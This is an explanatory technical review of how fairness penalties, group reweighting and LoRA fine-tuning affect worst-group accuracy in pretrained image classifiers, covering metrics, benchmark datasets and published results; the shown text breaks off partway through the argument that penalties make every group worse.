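# Fairness penalties and worst-group accuracy when fine-tuning pretrained image classifiers

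## Fine-tuning, groups and the ways of counting accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as waterbird or landbird. Developers usually start with a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned general visual features from a large collection of images, and train it further on the data for their own task. This further training, called fine-tuning, usually minimizes the average error over all the training images.

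A classifier can have high average accuracy and still do badly on some groups of images. It may recognise 95% of all birds, for example, but misclassify nearly half of the waterbirds pictured on land. When the images show people, or household objects from different parts of the world, this means the software works worse for some people than for others. One response is to add a fairness penalty, a term in the training loss that increases as results for different groups diverge. Researchers disagree about whether this helps the worst-off group, how much it lowers average accuracy, and whether simpler methods work better. They disagree partly because their studies use different pretrained models and count accuracy in different ways.

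### Three pretrained models

Many of the experiments start from ViT, DINO or CLIP. These models can all use the same network design, but they differ in what they learned from.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network cuts an image into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one extra vector to represent the whole image and passes the sequence through layers in which every vector takes in information from every other. The final state of the extra vector serves as the image's features, which a last layer turns into a score for each class. The "Base" size has 12 layers, vectors of length 768 and 86 million weights. In fairness studies, the name ViT usually also implies supervised pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the labels that come with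 the images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used up to 303 million labelled images. When trained without strong regularisation on only the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, ViT was a few percentage points less accurate than older convolutional networks of similar size.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) presents DINO, a method that trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, without labels. Each image yields two large crops and several small ones. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives all of them and learns to match the teacher's output for a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. A network could satisfy this objective by giving the same output for every image, so DINO also centres and sharpens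 the teacher's output to prevent this.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. One network encodes the image as a vector and another encodes the text. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between the vectors of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. CLIP can then classify images without any training on the task. It encodes the class names as text and picks the name whose vector is closest to the image's.

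CLIP models are not all trained on the same data, however. *FairLoRA* (Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues, 2024), which combines a fairness penalty with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, reports that its CLIP was trained on LAION-5B, another collection of image–text pairs, while its ViT and DINO were both trained on ImageNet. A difference between CLIP and the other two may therefore come from the data as much as from the method of pretraining.

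### Full fine-tuning, last-layer retraining and LoRA

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, θ0, and trains every weight. The old classification layer was built for different classes, so developers first replace it with a new one, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues initialize to zero.

Last-layer retraining keeps the learned features fixed and trains only the final layer. With 768 features and two classes, that layer has 1,538 adjustable numbers. The method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) begins with ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, then discards the final layer and trains a new one on a smaller set in which every group has equal weight. The fixed features can also come straight from pretraining. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a successor to DINO with 7 billion weights and reports strong results on a range of vision tasks,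 with the weights frozen in most of the experiments.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, sits between the two. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised it for language models in *LoRA*, but the principle applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The pretrained matrix θ0, with d rows and k columns, stays frozen. Training learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

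θ = θ0 + AB

Here A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. (Hu and colleagues write the product as BA; the letters here follow Sukumaran and colleagues.) The number of trainable values falls from d × k to r × (d + k). A 768 by 768 matrix in a ViT-Base has 589,824 weights, and its rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable values. A developer who corrects two such matrices in each of the 12 layers trains about 295,000 values, roughly 0.3% of the model.

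Training starts with A at zero and B at small random values, so the product AB is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. A and B cannot both start at zero, because the gradient of each contains the other as a factor, so neither would change during training. For an input x, the layer computes θ0x + (α/r)ABx during training. The constant α/r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. After training, the developer adds the scaled correction to θ0 and stores the result as one ordinary matrix, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes standard LoRA in nearly the same terms.

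LoRA is less flexible than full fine-tuning because its correction to each matrix can have rank r at most, though it approaches full fine-tuning as r rises. Sukumaran and colleagues mostly use ranks from 8 to 128. At rank 128, the correction to a 768 by 768 matrix already has a third as many values as the matrix itself.

Which weights to train and which loss to use are separate choices. A developer can add a fairness penalty to full fine-tuning or to LoRA, or use either method without one.

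### What an average loss does to a small group

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over the n training images. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. If ℓ is the loss on one image, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) = Σ_g p_g L_g(θ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, p_g the share of images in group g, and L_g the average loss within that group. Suppose a group holds 1% of the images. A change to the weights that cuts this group's loss by a whole unit lowers the total by 0.01, and a rise of slightly more than 0.01 in the loss on all the other images cancels the gain.

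The danger is greatest when a shortcut works for the majority. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds cut from photographs onto land or water backgrounds, with 95% of the training birds of each kind on the matching background. A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly but misclassifies every bird on a mismatched background. The link between background and bird type is a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class.

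Large networks can fit the exceptions in their training data too. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, until it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The worst group's small share of the loss cannot fully explain this gap, because the training loss was close to zero in every group. The network had fitted its 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning enough from them to recognise others reliably.

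They then added a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, so that it could no longer fit all the training data. Because the small group contributes little to the average loss, ordinary fine-tuning now did poorly on it in training as well as in testing. Average test accuracy was still 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy was 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images.

### One classifier, three "worst groups"

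How bad a classifier looks depends on how someone sorts the test images. Take an invented test set of 1,000 birds:

| Images | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Waterbirds on water | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Average accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right, here 948 out of 1,000, or 94.8%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, and the accuracy gap is the distance between the best group and the worst:

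worst-group accuracy = min_g acc_g

accuracy gap = max_g acc_g − min_g acc_g

Both need a list of groups, and the same 1,000 predictions give very different answers for different lists.

| Groups | Accuracy of each | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four combinations of bird and background | 99%, 70%, 95%, 60% | 60% | 39 points |
| Two backgrounds | land 96.4%, water 90% | 90% | 6.4 points |
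| Two classes | landbirds 97.1%, waterbirds 88% | 88% | 9.1 points |

Grouping images only by background hides the worst group. Average accuracy is lower on water than on land, but waterbirds on land have the lowest accuracy of any group. The 700 easily classified landbirds on land outnumber them and raise the average for that background.

Worst-group accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how the groups are defined, and published definitions vary. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) follows Sagawa and colleagues in treating each combination of class and spurious feature as a group, which gives four groups on Waterbirds. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses the background alone as the sensitive attribute. The same model could score 60% under one scheme and 90% under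 the other.

Some studies look at classes instead, and then usually report recall and the F1 score. For any one class, let TP be the number of its images that the classifier labels correctly, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of other images that it wrongly puts in the class. Then

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the waterbirds, TP is 220, FN is 30 and FP is 22, so recall is 0.88, precision is 0.91 and F1 is 0.89. For the landbirds, recall and F1 are both 0.97. Worst-class recall is therefore 0.88 and worst-class F1 is 0.89. F1 penalizes a classifier that raises its recall on a class by predicting that class too often. For example, a classifier that labels every bird a waterbird has perfect recall on waterbirds, but its F1 on them is only 0.4.

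Sukumaran and colleagues report the lowest recall, the lowest F1, and the difference between the best and worst F1. They use the word "groups" in their formulas, but say they penalize differences in loss between classes. A reader who takes the groups to be regions or backgrounds would misread the results.

### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Other measures of fairness compare kinds of error. They treat one class as positive, here the waterbirds, and need a second attribute that divides the images, here the background. The true positive rate is the share of real waterbirds that the classifier labels as waterbirds. The false positive rate is the share of landbirds that it also labels as waterbirds. With Y for the true class, Ŷ for the predicted class and A for the attribute, the equal opportunity difference between groups a and b is the gap in true positive rates:

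|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)|

The classifier correctly identifies 95% of the waterbirds on water and 60% of those on land, a difference of 0.35. With landbirds as the positive class, the same predictions give a difference of 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29, so the result also depends on which class is treated as positive. For more than two groups, Sukumaran and colleagues compare each group with all the others pooled and report the largest difference.

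Equalised odds asks for more. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced it as the requirement that Ŷ and A be independent once Y is known. With two classes this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) measures the violation as the sum of the two absolute differences. In the bird example, the false positive rates are 0.30 on water and 0.01 on land, a difference of 0.29. Adding the other difference, 0.35, gives a violation of 0.64.

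Neither measure requires a classifier to be accurate. Zietlow and colleagues point out that a constant or random classifier satisfies both perfectly. If a classifier labels all 1,000 birds as landbirds, both differences fall to zero, but average accuracy drops to 75% and worst-group accuracy over the four groups drops to zero.

Nor does equalised odds make groups equally accurate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* remarks that the criterion "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics". This holds for accuracy on the positives and accuracy on the negatives, each taken separately. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of the two. If π is the share of positives in a group, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

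accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

If every group has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, equalised odds holds exactly, but accuracy can still differ between groups. Accuracy is 0.81 + 0.07 = 0.88 in a group that is 90% positive and 0.09 + 0.63 = 0.72 in a group that is 10% positive. This 16-point gap closes only if the groups have the same share of positives or the classifier is equally accurate on positives and negatives.

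### The groups in Waterbirds, CelebA and GeoDE

Such differences in mix are large in the benchmarks. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. In this research, the task is usually to tell blond hair from other hair, and the groups are the four combinations of hair colour and gender. The counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

| Dataset and group | Training images | Share of training | Test images |
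|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| CelebA: women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA: men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA: blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA: blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

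Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on the two backgrounds, which Sagawa and colleagues chose in order to measure the rare groups more reliably. When they report an average, they weight the group accuracies by the training shares, as do LaBonte and colleagues. Any accuracy that combines groups depends on the groups' shares, unlike the four group accuracies themselves. A classifier with the four accuracies of the invented example would score 96.5% on Waterbirds with the training weights and 82.9% as a plain share of the test images. Its accuracy on water backgrounds would be 75.5% on the actual test images, against 90% in the invented set.

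CelebA's test set keeps the dataset's natural imbalance, so accuracy is hardest to measure on the worst group. The ordinary ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. If that group is the 180 blond men, sampling error alone gives the worst-group figure an uncertainty of about seven points either way, so a gain of two or three points from a new method could easily be noise. Studies also use CelebA for different tasks. Tan and colleagues, for example, predict wavy hair, so their group sizes are different.

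GeoDE has no tiny group of this kind. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) commissioned its 61,940 photographs of everyday objects from more than 4,500 paid workers. The photographs cover 40 classes, such as stove, house and bicycle, and six world regions. The smallest region, West Asia, has 8,752 images, and the largest, Africa, has 12,121. Even so, a CLIP model was right on 85.8% of the images from Europe and 78.7% of those from Africa. The model had not trained on GeoDE, so Africa's share of the dataset cannot explain the gap. Ramaswamy and colleagues point instead to web-scraped image collections, which come mostly from North America and Western Europe, and to real differences in how objects look from region to region.

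The same model's lowest accuracy for any class was 37.3%, for dustbins, far below its accuracy in its weakest region. Crossing class with region gives 240 groups averaging about 258 images, but the smallest, boats in the Americas, has 84. Sukumaran and colleagues hold back a fifth of GeoDE for testing, which leaves about 17 test images in that group. One more or fewer correct answer therefore changes its accuracy by about six points.

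## The view that a fairness penalty helps the worst-off group at little cost

Ordinary fine-tuning treats two classifiers with the same average loss as equally good, even if one makes most of its mistakes on a single group. A fairness penalty gives that classifier a higher total loss. Supporters see the main advantage as letting developers train against a disparity they object to, instead of hoping that more data or a better model will remove it.

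The penalty also adds little computation. Training already computes a loss for every image, so most penalties only need to average values that are already available. Sukumaran and colleagues report that their FairLoRA penalty adds almost no computation. They contrast it with searching for the right subset of weights to tune, which often takes a lot of computation, and with collecting special training data, which a developer may have to repeat for each notion of fairness.

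Most penalties need group labels during training, but the trained classifier takes only the image, so a clinic or a phone app can use it without asking for anyone's race or gender. When the groups are the classes, as they mostly are in FairLoRA, the ordinary training labels are enough.

### What the penalties measure

The penalties share one outer form:

J(θ) = L(θ) + λR(θ)

L is the average loss from ordinary fine-tuning, R is the penalty and λ is its strength. The simplest R is the absolute difference between the average losses of two groups, a and b:

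R = |L_a − L_b|

FairLoRA handles any number of groups by penalising the variance of their losses. It takes the squared distance of each group's loss from the mean over the G groups and adds up the results:

R = Σ_g (L_g − L̄)², where L̄ = (1/G) Σ_g L_g

Every group counts equally in L̄, whatever its size. The formula adds the squares without dividing by G, so it is strictly G times the variance.

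Other penalties compare predictions and ignore whether they are right. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the positive class, such as "smiling", and let f̄_a be its average over the images in group a. Gap regularisation, or GapReg, uses the difference of mean predictions:

R = |f̄_a − f̄_b|

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses this term as one part of a larger method. The term is a smooth substitute for demographic parity, the requirement that the classifier predict the positive class equally often in every group. Training needs a smooth substitute because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every yes-or-no prediction unchanged, which gives no gradient.

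Demographic parity is an awkward target when the groups really differ. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a collection are smiling, a perfect classifier has a penalty of 0.2, and a classifier with no penalty must be making mistakes. An equalised-odds penalty avoids this by comparing only images of the same true class y:

R = Σ_y |f̄_a,y − f̄_b,y|, for y = 0 and y = 1

A perfect classifier now has no penalty, but the penalty requires four averages from each batch of images instead of two. Tang and colleagues expected the extra condition to make training more complex and possibly less stable, so they chose demographic parity instead.

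FairCLIP, which Luo and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares whole distributions of CLIP's image–text similarity scores. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, write the objective as CLIP's usual loss plus

λ Σ_a d(S, S_a)

where S is the distribution of scores in a batch and S_a is the distribution in group a. The distance d is the Sinkhorn distance, roughly the least total movement that would turn one distribution into the other, with an added term that smooths the problem. It can pick up differences that a comparison of means would miss, such as one group having many more very low scores. But similar scores do not guarantee similar accuracy, and when Bakker and colleagues repeated the experiments, the distances shrank without any gain in fairness or performance.

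### How the variance penalty reweights the groups

The variance penalty looks like a second goal alongside accuracy. In practice it changes how much each group counts. With p_g as the share of the data in group g, the gradient of the full objective is

∇J = Σ_g p_g ∇L_g + 2λ Σ_g (L_g − L̄)(∇L_g − ∇L̄)

The deviations L_g − L̄ add up to zero, so the part with ∇L̄ drops out. What remains is a weighted sum of the group gradients:

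∇J = Σ_g w_g ∇L_g, where w_g = p_g + 2λ(L_g − L̄)

Sukumaran and colleagues derive the corresponding gradients for the two LoRA matrices. The same weights appear in these gradients, so the penalty balances the groups in the same way under LoRA as under full fine-tuning.

The group weights always add up to 1. Groups with above-average loss gain weight and the others lose it. If two groups have 95% and 5% of the data and losses of 0.1 and 0.9, the mean of the two losses is 0.5, so the deviations are −0.4 and 0.4.

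| Penalty strength λ | Weight of the larger group | Weight of the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 1.19 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −7.05 | 8.05 |

When λ is about 0.56, the two groups have equal weight, as they would if the developer had balanced the data. Above about 1.19, the larger group's weight is negative, so the updates from its images act to raise its loss. That loss can still fall if both groups need similar changes to the network, because the strong updates from the smaller group then help both.

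If nothing could reduce the smaller group's loss, training would close the gap by raising the larger group's loss. The objective is then lowest when the difference in losses is 0.95/λ. At λ = 10, the difference is about 0.1, and the larger group's loss has risen from 0.1 to about 0.8. Sukumaran and colleagues acknowledge that a model could equalise its classes by doing badly on all of them. They argue that the ordinary loss prevents this, and they did not see it in any of their experiments. The argument is sound for small λ, but they searched for the best value between 0.01 and 100.

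The number of groups also matters, because a penalty strength that is mild for two groups can be severe for 40. GeoDE has 40 classes, and if they are equally common, each has a share of 0.025. At λ = 1, a class then gets a negative weight as soon as its loss is 0.0125 below the mean.

### Losses near zero and batches without the rare group

By the same formula, the penalty does very little when every group's training loss is small. Suppose training continues until the two losses are 0.001 and 0.009. The smaller group's loss is still nine times the larger group's, but at λ = 1 the weights are 0.942 and 0.058, almost the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. If every group's training loss is below ε, the penalty cannot shift any weight by more than 2λε.

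This problem affects large networks such as Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds ResNet-50, whose training loss was near zero even in the group it later failed on. A variance penalty might have changed how training reached that point, but it would have had almost nothing left to correct at the end. Developers can preserve the differences in training loss between groups by stopping early or by limiting how closely the network fits the data.

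The absolute difference of losses, by contrast, moves each of the two weights by λ, however small the gap is. At λ = 1, the larger group therefore has a weight of −0.05 whenever its loss is lower, even slightly. The effect still fades eventually, because the gradients of the losses shrink as the network fits its training images.

A second difficulty is that FairLoRA computes its variance on each mini-batch, the small random set of images used for one training step. If a group has share p, a batch of B images contains none of its members with probability (1 − p)^B. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so 69% of random batches of 32 contain none of them, as do 22% of batches of 128. On those steps the penalty cannot act on the worst-off group. When the groups are 40 classes, a batch of 32 images always leaves some of them out.

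A batch with one or two images from the rare group is not much better, since the group's average loss then depends on only those images. Squaring the differences between groups makes this worse because random differences never cancel in a sum of squares, so the penalty is positive on most batches even when the model does equally well on every group.

The usual remedy is to sample each group separately, as FairCLIP does when it computes its distances. This matters because 97.3% of the samples in FairCLIP's medical dataset come from the largest language group, so a random batch of 32 would contain only that group 42% of the time.

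### From penalties to changing weights

If a penalty amounts to a set of changing weights, a developer can also set the weights directly. Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, start from a constraint instead of a fixed penalty. For equal accuracy, the constraint is that each group's error rate e_k match the overall error rate ē. They attach a multiplier μ_k to each constraint and update it after every training step:

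μ_k ← μ_k + η(ē − e_k)

With η = 0.01, the value they recommend, the multiplier of a group with too many errors falls a little at each step. After collecting terms, each group has the weight p_k(1 + Σ_j μ_j) − μ_k, which rises as the group's multiplier falls. In a 95:5 split, if the error rates stayed at 10% for the larger group and 90% for the smaller, their weights would reach 0.23 and 0.77 after 100 steps, and the larger group's weight would turn negative after about 131. The pressure to reduce the difference in error rates grows for as long as the difference lasts, whereas a variance penalty with a fixed λ applies the same pressure throughout.

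Maheshwari and Perrot show that reaching a fair model sometimes requires negative weights. Their method, FairGrad, adds little computation and can fine-tune an existing unfair model. They found it competitive with standard fairness methods, including on vision tasks, but warn that it can be unreliable with few samples per group, because the model may be fair on the training set and unfair on new images.

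The link between penalties and weights is exact in work by Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*. Their method, FairDRO, looks for the weights q_a that make the weighted loss as large as possible, within a limit ρ on how far the weights may stray from equality. The result is

max_q Σ_a q_a L_a = L̄ + √(ρ · Var(L_a))

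Training against the worst allowed weighting is therefore the same as adding a penalty on the standard deviation of the group losses. With two groups, the weights are (1 + √ρ)/2 for the worse-off group and (1 − √ρ)/2 for the other. Setting ρ to 0.49 gives weights of 0.85 and 0.15, the same as the variance penalty at λ = 1 in the table above. But FairDRO keeps these weights even when the difference between the group losses is small, and the better-off group's weight becomes negative once ρ exceeds 1.

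FairDRO applies this separately within each class, so it compares, say, young people of different ethnic groups with each other. It also deals with the batch problem by including equal numbers from every combination of class and group in each batch, and by recomputing the weights from the whole training set after each pass.

Jung and colleagues tested it on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs. They used a ResNet-18 to classify people from four ethnic groups into three age classes. The baseline already gave equal weight to every combination of age and ethnicity.

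| Method on UTKFace | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced baseline | 78.83% | 61.00% | 19.42 points |
| FairDRO | 79.48% | 65.75% | 14.25 points |
| FairDRO with no negative weights | 78.37% | 66.50% | 13.75 points |
| FairDRO without separate treatment of classes | 78.25% | 45.75% | 20.75 points |

Balanced accuracy here is the mean over all combinations of age and ethnicity, and the gap is the largest difference between ethnic groups within a class, averaged over the classes. The results are good evidence for the view, because the worst group gained almost five points over a baseline that was already balanced, and the average did not fall. The gain does not seem to depend on negative weights, since the version without them did slightly better for the worst group. Without separate treatment of classes, the worst group lost 15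 points.

Jung and colleagues describe only their language model as pretrained, so their ResNet-18 result may reflect training from random weights rather than fine-tuning.

They also tried penalizing the variance within each class directly. On UTKFace, this penalty cut the gap further than FairDRO did, to 12.33 points, but balanced accuracy fell to 77.25%. On a set of online comments, it made training diverge. A smaller gap also did not always mean higher worst-group accuracy. On Adult, a table of census records, FairDRO cut the gap from 6.83 to 1.99 points, but worst-group accuracy fell from 76.86% to 75.60%.

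### Penalties on pretrained vision transformers

Tang and colleagues tested a case closer to the one at issue. They froze a pretrained ViT-B/16 and trained only small added layers, called adapters, and a classifier on top. One of their comparisons isolates the effect of penalising the difference of mean predictions, because the two models are otherwise the same. On CelebA photographs, the penalty raised accuracy at recognising smiles from 89.6% to 91.4% and cut the difference in true positive rates between men and women from 6.9 to 1.1 points. For the "big nose" label, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.7%, but the difference in true positive rates between younger and older people fell from 26.4 to 11.6 points.

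On the smiling task, the worse-off group probably gained, since accuracy rose while the gap shrank. But Tang and colleagues report only gaps, not worst-group accuracy. They also took each figure from the setting with the highest accuracy, which favours a method with more settings to try.

Their full method, FairNVT, adds a second set of adapters that learns to recognise the sensitive attribute, such as gender. It adds random noise to the output of these adapters before passing it to the classifier, and uses further penalties that aim to reduce the information about the attribute in the task features. It still requires group labels only during training.

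Zhou, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *FairNet*, try to protect the larger group by leaving the network unchanged for most of its images. A small detector uses the network's internal features to estimate whether an image belongs to the minority group, and the network applies a LoRA correction only if the estimate passes a threshold. Because the detector estimates group membership, FairNet needs no group label at prediction time.

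The correction learns from triplets of images. For a minority image a, a majority image m of the same class and a contrasting image n, the loss is

max(0, D(z_a, z_m) − D(z_a, z_n) + margin)

where z stands for an image's features and D for the distance between them. Training moves the minority image closer to the majority image of its own class and away from the contrasting one. The penalty thus acts on features, and better accuracy for the minority should follow if the majority's features are easier to classify.

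Zhou and colleagues also work out when overall accuracy will hold up. Let p be the minority's share, TPR the rate at which the detector flags minority images and FPR the rate at which it wrongly flags the others. The change in overall accuracy is

p × TPR × (minority gain) − (1 − p) × FPR × (majority loss)

Here the gain and the loss are the changes in accuracy if the correction were applied to everyone in the group. Suppose the minority is 5% of the data, the correction would raise the minority's accuracy by 20 points and lower the majority's by 5, and the detector finds 80% of minority images. Overall accuracy then does not fall if the detector wrongly flags no more than about 17% of the majority, which is easy to achieve for many attributes. But the formula assumes that the correction works as well on flagged images as on the rest of the group, and it takes the minority's gain as given.

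Zhou and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy with no loss of overall performance. Tang and colleagues then ran FairNet on their own ViT set-up and got mixed results. Each gap below is the average of the differences in true positive and false positive rates, in points.

| Task and groups | Ordinary adapter: accuracy, gap | FairNet: accuracy, gap | FairNVT: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
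| Smiling, by gender | 89.6%, 5.2 | 90.7%, 1.9 | 93.1%, 2.5 |
| Big nose, by age | 81.2%, 22.0 | 84.2%, 15.2 | 83.4%, 11.1 |
| Wavy hair, by gender | 84.4%, 27.6 | 82.5%, 17.1 | 87.8%, 17.1 |
| Gender, by age (UTKFace) | 97.3%, 3.1 | 95.5%, 2.9 | 97.7%, 0.9 |

FairNVT narrowed the fairness gap and raised accuracy on all four tasks. FairNet narrowed every gap but lost nearly two points of accuracy on two of the tasks, so the claim that it does not reduce overall accuracy did not hold in this set-up.

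The ordinary adapter may be a weak baseline, though. Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, fine-tuned a ViT of the same size with ordinary LoRA and no fairness term. When predicting smiling, with gender as the group, the model reached 93.0% accuracy, and its gap by the same measure works out at 2.4 points. That is level with the full FairNVT method. The two studies split CelebA and sampled the classes differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better ordinary training could account for much of the gain on this task.

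Kamalaruban and colleagues tested penalties for cases in which the developer may not see the sensitive attribute. An auditor trains one LoRA adapter to recognise gender and passes it to the developer, who then trains the task adapter with a penalty on the overlap between the two adapters. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on all four tasks. The difference in true positive rates barely changed for smiling, rose slightly for age on UTKFace (from 7.0 to 7.6 points) and fell for hats (from 2.8 to 1.2).

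The large improvement came on baldness, where the gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 43.3 to 1.7 points. The paper doesn't report worst-group accuracy, but the gap and ratio it gives imply that the lower true positive rate rose from about 52% to 98%. This is weak support for the view, because the reported prediction rates imply that the model labelled fewer than ten women bald in the whole test set, so a handful of photographs could account for the change.

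Medical images provide some of the few worst-group results for a pretrained model. In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) adapted CLIP to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from 10,000 retinal scans with clinical notes. They used a language model to rewrite the notes, removing or randomising details such as race and gender. They also applied two penalties to the image features. The first reduced mutual information, a measure of how much the features and the patient's group reveal about each other. The second penalised features from which another network could predict the group.

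Elhabebe and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with glaucoma above one without it, so chance is 50%. They tested the models both without further training and with a new final layer trained on fixed features.

| Model | Overall AUC | Worst group by race | By gender | By ethnicity | By language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | 68.4% | 67.0% | 65.4% | 62.2% | 56.3% |
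| FairEnc, no further training | 74.0% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 65.1% | 61.7% |
| CLIP, new final layer | 73.7% | 73.3% | 71.3% | 64.4% | 61.1% |
| FairEnc, new final layer | 75.6% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 67.8% | 61.1% |

Without further training, the worst group gained three to six points on every attribute, and overall AUC also rose. Both results fit the view. With a new final layer, the advantage over CLIP shrank in most cases and disappeared for language.

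The penalties seem to account for part of the improvement. Adding both to the rewritten notes raised overall AUC from 70.7% to 74.0% and reduced the equalised-odds difference, averaged over the four attributes, from 14.8 to 8.7 points. But each result averages only three runs, and the 74.0% AUC has a standard deviation of 3 points. The fairness gain was also sensitive to the strength of each penalty. Halving or doubling λ for the mutual-information penalty raised the difference from 8.7 to about 13 points, and the same changes to the other penalty raised it to 14 and 16 points. Because the gain shrinks so much on either side of the chosen strengths, it may be partly luck.

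A second dataset, of 1,158 colour photographs of the retina from 656 patients in Egypt, gave the opposite result for the worst-off group. Elhabebe and colleagues trained only a new final layer on it. FairEnc had smaller differences than CLIP in both equalised odds and demographic parity, for gender and for age. But its overall AUC was lower, at 71.7% against 75.1%, and so was its worst-group AUC, at 70.0% against 72.9% by gender and 66.6% against 71.0% by age.

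## The view that fairness penalties make every group worse

On the Egyptian retinal photographs, FairEnc narrowed the gaps between patient groups but made the classifier less accurate for the worst-off group. Zietlow and colleagues argued in 2022 that such results are normal when developers apply fairness methods to large image classifiers. Philosophers have long objected to levelling down, which closes a gap only by making the better-off group worse off. Zietlow and colleagues described a harsher outcome, in which both groups lose accuracy. They gave a theoretical reason to expect penalties to fail in large networks, then compared seven existing methods on CelebA.

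### Noise, bias and variance

The theory splits a classifier's error on a new image into three sources. Imagine training the same network many times, each time on a fresh sample of images, and then running every copy on one photograph. Let y* be the best possible prediction for it, and y_m the prediction that most copies make. Noise, N, is how often the photograph's label differs from y*, since people may disagree about it. Bias, B, is 1 if y_m differs from y* and 0 if it does not. Variance, V, is the share of copies whose prediction differs from y_m. The expected error is then

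err = c₁N + B + c₂V

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the image. With two classes and no noise, c₂ is 1 if most copies are right and −1 if most are wrong. If two copies in ten misclassify the photograph, bias is 0, variance is 0.2 and the error is 0.2. If eight in ten misclassify it, bias is 1, variance is again 0.2 and the error is 0.8.

Averaging over the images in groups a and b, with the factors folded into the terms, gives the difference in error between them:

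gap = |(N_a + B_a + V_a) − (N_b + B_b + V_b)|

In a small model, such as a logistic regression on a dozen columns of census data, most of the error comes from noise and bias, which also cause errors on the training data. A penalty that evens out the training errors should therefore even out the errors on new data.

For large image classifiers, Zietlow and colleagues remove the first two terms. Most image collections keep one label per picture, so the data contain no disagreement and N is zero. A large network can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, so they take B to be about zero as well. What remains is

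gap ≈ |V_a − V_b|

Variance raises the error only on images outside the training set, so a penalty on differences in training error is close to zero whatever V_a and V_b are. The Waterbirds ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues is an example.

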